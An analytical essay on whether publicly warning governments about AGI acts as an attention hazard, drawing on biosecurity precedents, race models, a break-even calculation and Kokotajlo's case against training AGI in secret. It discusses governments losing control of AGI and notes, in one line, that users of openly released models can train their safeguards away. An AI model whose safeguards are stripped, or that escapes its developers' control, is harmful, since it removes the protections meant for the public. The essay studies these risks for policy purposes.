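An attention hazard needs an adversary who can't investigate every option. Al-Qaeda was such an adversary. Its search for biological weapons began with a deputy leader, a library book and one hired microbiologist. The United States and China have large intelligence services and thousands of scientists who read the literature. Even a halt in publication can alert a state, as it alerted Georgy Flerov when American papers on fission stopped appearing. Lewis and colleagues advise sharing easily discovered ideas when the adversaries are few and sophisticated, and it's easy to see that a machine able to do most cognitive work would make its owner powerful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries.

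But a state's attention is limited too, particularly at the top. An analyst may write a sensible paper on AGI that no minister reads. Rendall and colleagues think that without concrete evidence, policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. American officials largely did so for years after a White House council described the possibility in 2016. A famous scientist who meets a president for half an hour might persuade him even if a report had not.

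A persuaded state is also far more dangerous than a persuaded terrorist. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same information can be harmless if a would-be bioterrorist has it and hazardous if a rogue state does, because the two differ in the money, equipment and skill they can put into using it. Al-Zawahiri's interest cost al-Qaeda a few thousand dollars, which a government putting $100 billion a year into AGI would spend about every second.

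A government is therefore less likely than a terrorist to need the hint, but could do more harm with it. So far, officials have mostly overcome their disbelief after seeing a working product or a rival's success. A warning probably adds little to such evidence, and less with each new model.

### An adversary who is also the regulator

No good could come from al-Zawahiri hearing American warnings about biological weapons. Any benefit had to come from other listeners, such as Congress and hospitals. With AGI, the government that might race to build it is also the one that would have to license developers, inspect data centres and sign a treaty.

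*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes both a policy of halting AI development and one of racing ahead. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, want the world to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would have to build and enforce it. They also describe a US National Project, in which the US government races to superintelligence and tries to control everyone else's AI. They judge that the National Project would carry a high risk of losing control of AI, of war and of a lasting bad regime. If the world builds an Off Switch and uses it, they rate the first two risks low and the third medium. Largely the same American officials would choose between these policies. One of the questions Barnett and Scher consider most important is how to build a common understanding of the danger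 so that governments will support an Off Switch, which nobody can do by keeping governments uninformed.

Others expect officials who hear about AGI to focus on its power and ignore its risks. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre writes that there is "no doubt" that certain military and national security leaders are privately discussing how to get the technology first, not how to avoid its risks. Outsiders can't check this claim, but it is plausible because these leaders' job is to worry about rivals. Aguirre still doesn't recommend silence. He argues publicly that governments are wrong to assume they could control AGI once they had it.

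Governments may also respond by taking control of AI at home, rather than by racing or signing a treaty. In *Locked Down*, a 2026 essay on American policy, Leicht expects this once the danger is visible enough. He reports that the Trump administration stopped Anthropic from widening access to one of its security projects and told OpenAI to delay a series of models. When officials felt left out of a decision, they imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. The administration accepted the model's release only after rounds of negotiation, in which Anthropic demonstrated how the model would refuse dangerous requests. An executive order has also given the National Security Agency a role in deciding which models count as security matters.

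*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post, argues that states are unlikely to act on the risk of extinction out of moral duty, but will want to control AGI and limit its spread once they see it as a route to power. Fewer people could then misuse AGI or lose control of it, but anyone who seized one of the few remaining systems could more easily hold power permanently.

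The case for discretion assumes that governments which believe in AGI will mostly race to build it. It leaves out the possibility that they will take charge of their AI companies, which would do some good. An advocate of discretion can fairly reply that taking charge of the companies also puts a government in a better position to race, so briefing a government to help it regulate AI also informs a potential rival.

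### Malice and haste

A terrorist wants to do harm, so telling him that a germ is deadly gives him a reason to use it. A government that builds AGI usually wants wealth or security, and would suffer with everyone else if it lost control of the AGI. The part of a warning about AGI that describes this danger therefore gives the government a reason not to build it, or to build it slowly.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race with no malicious players. A disaster hurts both states equally, and all the risk comes from cutting safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues mean the model to cover biological weapons as well as AI, and one of their examples is the anthrax that escaped from a Soviet laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed people living nearby. Whether the danger comes from malice or haste therefore depends mainly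 on whether the actors are terrorists or states, and only partly on whether the technology is biological or AI.

Harm from AGI could still be intentional. A state might build AGI to dominate other states, and it might succeed. A warning about loss of control would not worry a ruler who was sure his engineers could control it.

Knowing the danger may not slow down a frightened government either. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who think officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. The Manhattan Project came close to such a decision. The physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. The calculations showed that the disaster was improbable, but he and others stayed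 worried until after the first test. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, also suggests that a state's caution depends on how it regards its rival. When the competitors are moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. When they are highly hostile, it may use the technology while still behind. An official who hears both that AGI is dangerous and that an implacable enemy has nearly built it may well act on the second claim.

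### A technology that its makers advertise

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to talk about AGI, whereas nobody had a commercial reason to tell al-Qaeda about anthrax. The Wire China describes essays in which chief executives such as Sam Altman predict AGI within a few years, and reports that the leading companies are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars to reach it. President Trump has already said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), so a researcher who declines to repeat the claim that AI brings power hardly changes what officials hear.

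AI also has enormous civilian value. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to call the competition over AI as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. They agree, however, that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. Governments would want AI for hospitals, factories and tax offices even if they had never heard that it could give them decisive power. The closest biological counterpart to AI is biotechnology as a whole, which nobody has proposed hiding from governments.

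But officials know that companies exaggerate, so they may discount their claims. A warning is more believable from someone who has nothing to sell and wants the product restricted, and it could convince people who had dismissed the same claim as marketing. It could also draw attention to military uses that an advertisement about office work leaves out.

The companies have also promoted the rivalry between states, however. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China to that country's 2017 AI plan. Soon afterwards, the defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored article. According to Transformer, technology companies then used the race with China to head off regulation. Mark Zuckerberg was already making this kind of argument when he testified to the Senate in 2018,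 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. Officials who see AI as a contest between countries probably got the idea from lobbyists or generals.

### Whether attention can be withdrawn

The biologists' point that silence keeps options open also holds for AGI. According to Leicht, American controls on AI accumulate because officials overreach and critics usually make them give up only some of the new powers. A national programme to build AGI would be at least as hard to undo, since its contractors and staff would want it to continue.

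Governments sometimes lose interest or change course. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. They take this as a sign that the government has not consistently tried to race.

Silence about AGI also removes options. A terrorist who has overlooked a weapon may continue to overlook it, so defenders often lose little by waiting. But AGI may arrive whether or not anybody warns about it, and preparing for it takes time. Leicht wants Congress to pass even a minimal law soon, because laws written in reaction to a crisis have often given more power to the executive. He cites the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed hurriedly after the attacks of September 2001.

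The means of controlling AI may also get weaker. Barnett and Scher note that training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which makes large projects easier for other countries to see and stop, but they warn that this could change. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. If that happens before a government hears a convincing warning, the government will have fewer ways to act on it than it has today.

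### When one state's interest provokes another's

The comparison with biosecurity holds best for states' fear of being overtaken by rivals, as long as the precedent is state biological weapons programmes and not al-Qaeda. Britain and the United States built biological weapons partly because they overestimated Germany. Al-Qaeda may have copied Aum Shinrikyo, but it was not afraid that Aum would overtake it.

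Rendall and colleagues argue that something similar could happen with AGI. China doesn't obviously talk or act in public as if it were racing the United States to superintelligence, but it may feel compelled to if it comes to believe a race is under way. They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government with a secret project would try to look as though it had none. But if he is right, a speech in Washington about beating China may do more to start a Chinese programme than any technical paper, because Beijing would see the speech's effects in American budgets and export controls.

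States can also reassure each other, and secrecy makes this harder. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, as in the one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a state's performance is its capability minus its level of safety. But the better performer doesn't always win. Its chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is and on *m*, which measures how decisive a small lead is. Luck matters a lot when *m* is low, but the better performer nearly always wins when *m* is very high.

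Suppose two equally capable states take full precautions, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If one state cuts its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 52% when *m* is 1 and to 73% when *m* is 10. But it now has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, so its expected payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by 0.9. The result is 0.47 when *m* is 1 and 0.66 when *m* is 10, so cutting safety benefits the state only in the more decisive race, where *m* is 10.

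Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both states' capabilities is less risky than each state knowing only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. This is an argument for helping governments see how far along their rivals are. It is also a reason to be careful about claiming that a lead of a few months will settle everything, because officials who believe this will behave as if the race were highly decisive, whether or not it is.

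### A break-even calculation

These considerations conflict, and a simple calculation with invented inputs illustrates how they combine. Let *p0* be the chance that the listener pursues the technology without a warning, and *p1* the chance that it does so after one. Let *d* be the share of the harm that the warning averts by helping people prepare. If pursuit would cause harm *H*, the expected harm is *p0* × *H* without the warning and *p1* × (1 − *d*) × *H* with it. The warning reduces expected harm only if *d* exceeds 1 − *p0*/*p1*.

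A warning may also change how recklessly the listener behaves. Suppose it multiplies the harm from a pursuit by *r*, so that *r* = 1.5 means 50% more harm. The warning then reduces expected harm if *d* exceeds 1 − *p0*/(*r* × *p1*).

| The listener would pursue it anyway | *p0* | *p1* | *d* must exceed | The same, if *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably not | 0.05 | 0.15 | 67% | 78% |
| As likely as not | 0.5 | 0.7 | 29% | 52% |
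| Almost certainly | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% | 34% |

The top row resembles the biosecurity specialist's problem. The warning triples a small chance, so the preparation it prompts has to avert two-thirds of the harm to break even. In the middle row the warning adds twenty percentage points, compared with ten in the top row, but the threshold is much lower because it depends on the proportional increase. In the bottom row nearly everyone who could act on the warning was going to act anyway, so preparation that averts just over 1% of the harm is enough.

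With *r* at 1.5, the bottom threshold rises from 1% to 34%. The listener has learned almost nothing new from the warning, but it has made the race worse. Wording can therefore matter even after secrecy no longer serves a purpose. If the wording instead makes the listener slightly more careful, so that *r* is 0.9, the bottom threshold falls below zero, and the warning is worth giving even if it leads to no other preparation.

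Which row fits AGI depends on what counts as pursuing it. If developing powerful AI counts, the United States and China both belong in the bottom row, because both are certain to continue. If only a crash programme to reach superintelligence first counts, China's government may be closer to the middle row, provided Rendall and colleagues are right about China. A badly worded warning has to avert more than half of the harm in that row, so the case for discretion is stronger there than in the bottom row.

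The calculation also treats *p1* and *d* as separate, which suits terrorism better than AGI. Al-Qaeda decided whether to pursue biological weapons, while other people prepared for an attack. With AGI, the same government may decide whether to build it and also prepare for its dangers, so a warning that frightens officials into regulating AGI may also push them to build it.

The formula leaves out timing. Suppose a government was certain to start a programme in 2030 and a warning makes it start in 2026. Both probabilities are 1, so the formula sets the threshold at zero, even though the world has lost four years for safety work. The formula also leaves out the size of programmes, since spending a few thousand dollars and running a Manhattan Project both count as pursuit. Someone could include both timing and size in *r*, but *r* would then be little more than a guess about all the important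 factors.

The model also leaves out trust. Officials who discover that researchers withheld information from them may not listen to those researchers in an emergency. Researchers who exaggerate, as American officials did about bioterrorism, can also lose credibility. Either loss would affect every later warning, so a calculation about a single warning can't include it.

### Kokotajlo's change of mind

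Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, used to think that openness about AGI development was bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race, which somebody would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI to seize power. He explains why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025).

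He guesses that companies typically announce an important new capability three to nine months after they first have it. He expects that, by default, they will keep such capabilities secret for longer as they approach AGI, because they will fear public backlash, competitors and being shut down. A few dozen people would then have to decide whether the most powerful AI in the world was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of those people's concerns to take seriously.

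Kokotajlo expects this group to include the White House. If a company kept the president uninformed and an employee exposed the project, the president might shut it down. A president who already knew about it would see that employee as a traitor.

Biosecurity's usual compromise, briefing the relevant officials but not the public, is therefore harder to apply to AGI. Officials briefed about a pathogen are mostly trying to defend against it. In Kokotajlo's scenario, a private briefing leads officials to protect the AGI project and shuts out people who might have caught its mistakes. Leicht sees signs of this in Washington, where the administration plans to classify which models it considers frontier models and has declined to publish its framework for controlling access to them.

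Kokotajlo changed his mind for three reasons. He came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could whether or not anyone announced a milestone, and that China's government would find out anyway. The Manhattan Project, he notes, kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also decided that he had treated openness as all or nothing, when the public could know what the latest systems can do without terrorists getting the files needed to run them. Finally, he had underestimated the danger of concentrated power. He had once hoped to prevent its abuse by ensuring good people reached AGI first, but now thinks even good people would be tempted.

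He proposes that companies promise not to train AGI in secret and publish the best scores of their internal models. They would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to any model they were still using internally. They would also publish their reasons for thinking the model safe, and let employees criticise those reasons without asking permission. He concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but estimates that between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower would go into checking for danger.

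Kokotajlo's argument is weakest where he assumes that rivals will race regardless. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence at all. If they are right, a public announcement that an American company had nearly reached AGI might speed China up. Kokotajlo's argument about espionage still holds, because secrecy protects little if Beijing is likely to steal the secret, and it mainly keeps Congress, independent scientists and the public uninformed. A Chinese government that learned of the project from its spies might also assume the worst about it.

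One reader raised a different objection, that if a company told the public it was about to build superintelligence and tried to set up a democratic process for deciding the AI's goals, the American government would take over and subvert the process. On this view, openness would only determine which small group ends up with the power. The objection is serious, but it applies equally to secrecy, since Kokotajlo expects the White House to be involved in the secret project too.

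Kokotajlo was writing about companies that hide what they have built. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) comes closer to the case of researchers who avoid discussing AGI with officials. It proposes public measures of how close the world is to the point where a state could reach AGI through an all-out effort. It acknowledges that these measures might be an information hazard, because a state could use them to time a sprint, but concludes that the benefits probably outweigh this risk. Democracies could notice that a rival might have started in secret, and others could take precautions. The alternative is states "groping privately for answers". The paper was written before ChatGPT, when there was much more left to conceal.

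AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* adds that a military programme's secrecy rules would prevent the open research and broad collaboration needed to solve hard safety problems. Secrecy caused the same problem for biologists studying botulinum toxin H.

### What may still be worth holding back

None of this requires people to describe AGI as a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, explains that the word implies a definite goal, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. Losing a race to AGI is frightening mainly if the winner gains a decisive advantage, so calling AI development a race also suggests that coming second is worthless.

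An article on Lawfare, a website about national security law, argues that military AI is a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no finish line. It also describes how lobbyists used the race metaphor to oppose AI regulation by American states, arguing that a patchwork of state laws would slow the country down in its race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that such thinking leads nations to put speed before control. It cites a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, which found that strategic pressure had repeatedly led governments to trade safety for performance, and that decision-makers had gone ahead with nuclear tests without properly evaluating the risk.

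Researchers can respect these concerns without hiding anything. Those who think AGI would bring great military power can say so, and add that its builder might lose control of it, that spies might soon erase any lead, and that the evidence of a Chinese race for superintelligence is thin. Bostrom's remedy for partial information was to supply the rest, which in this case is calming. Adding this context is a much smaller demand on researchers than discretion about AGI.

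A speaker can raise alarm about the danger of AGI without raising alarm about China. The one-sentence statement of 2023 on the risk of extinction got a great deal of attention without mentioning a rival. The usual argument for stronger language is that officials ignore anything milder. This has some force, since the White House report of 2016 was measured and changed nothing about long-term policy. Restraint by a few researchers may also achieve little while presidents and chief executives talk about winning.

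The effect of wording is uncertain because *r* is a guess. Researchers could estimate it roughly by giving security officials differently worded briefings and asking which policies they would support. The answers would be only weak evidence, since officials would face no consequences for choosing caution in a survey.

The case for withholding technical results draws more on biosecurity and holds up better. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are clearly a data hazard, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Many people who might misuse them could never have built such a model themselves, and Lewis and colleagues advise the most caution under these conditions. According to Leicht, users of an openly released model can train its safeguards away. Tiered access therefore suits weights, as it suits gene sequences, but it does not suit the claim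 that AGI brings power.

Secrecy about methods probably only delays their spread. The Lawfare article describes AI knowledge as leaky, because competitors rapidly copy it or use one model's answers to train another. A delay of a few months could still be valuable to a developer that used the time to make its model safer.

Rendall and colleagues argue that no country wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing this. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These devices were no help in designing a bigger bomb. Research on controlling AI is harder to separate from research on making it more capable. For example, the method that taught ChatGPT to follow instructions came partly from people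 working on safety.
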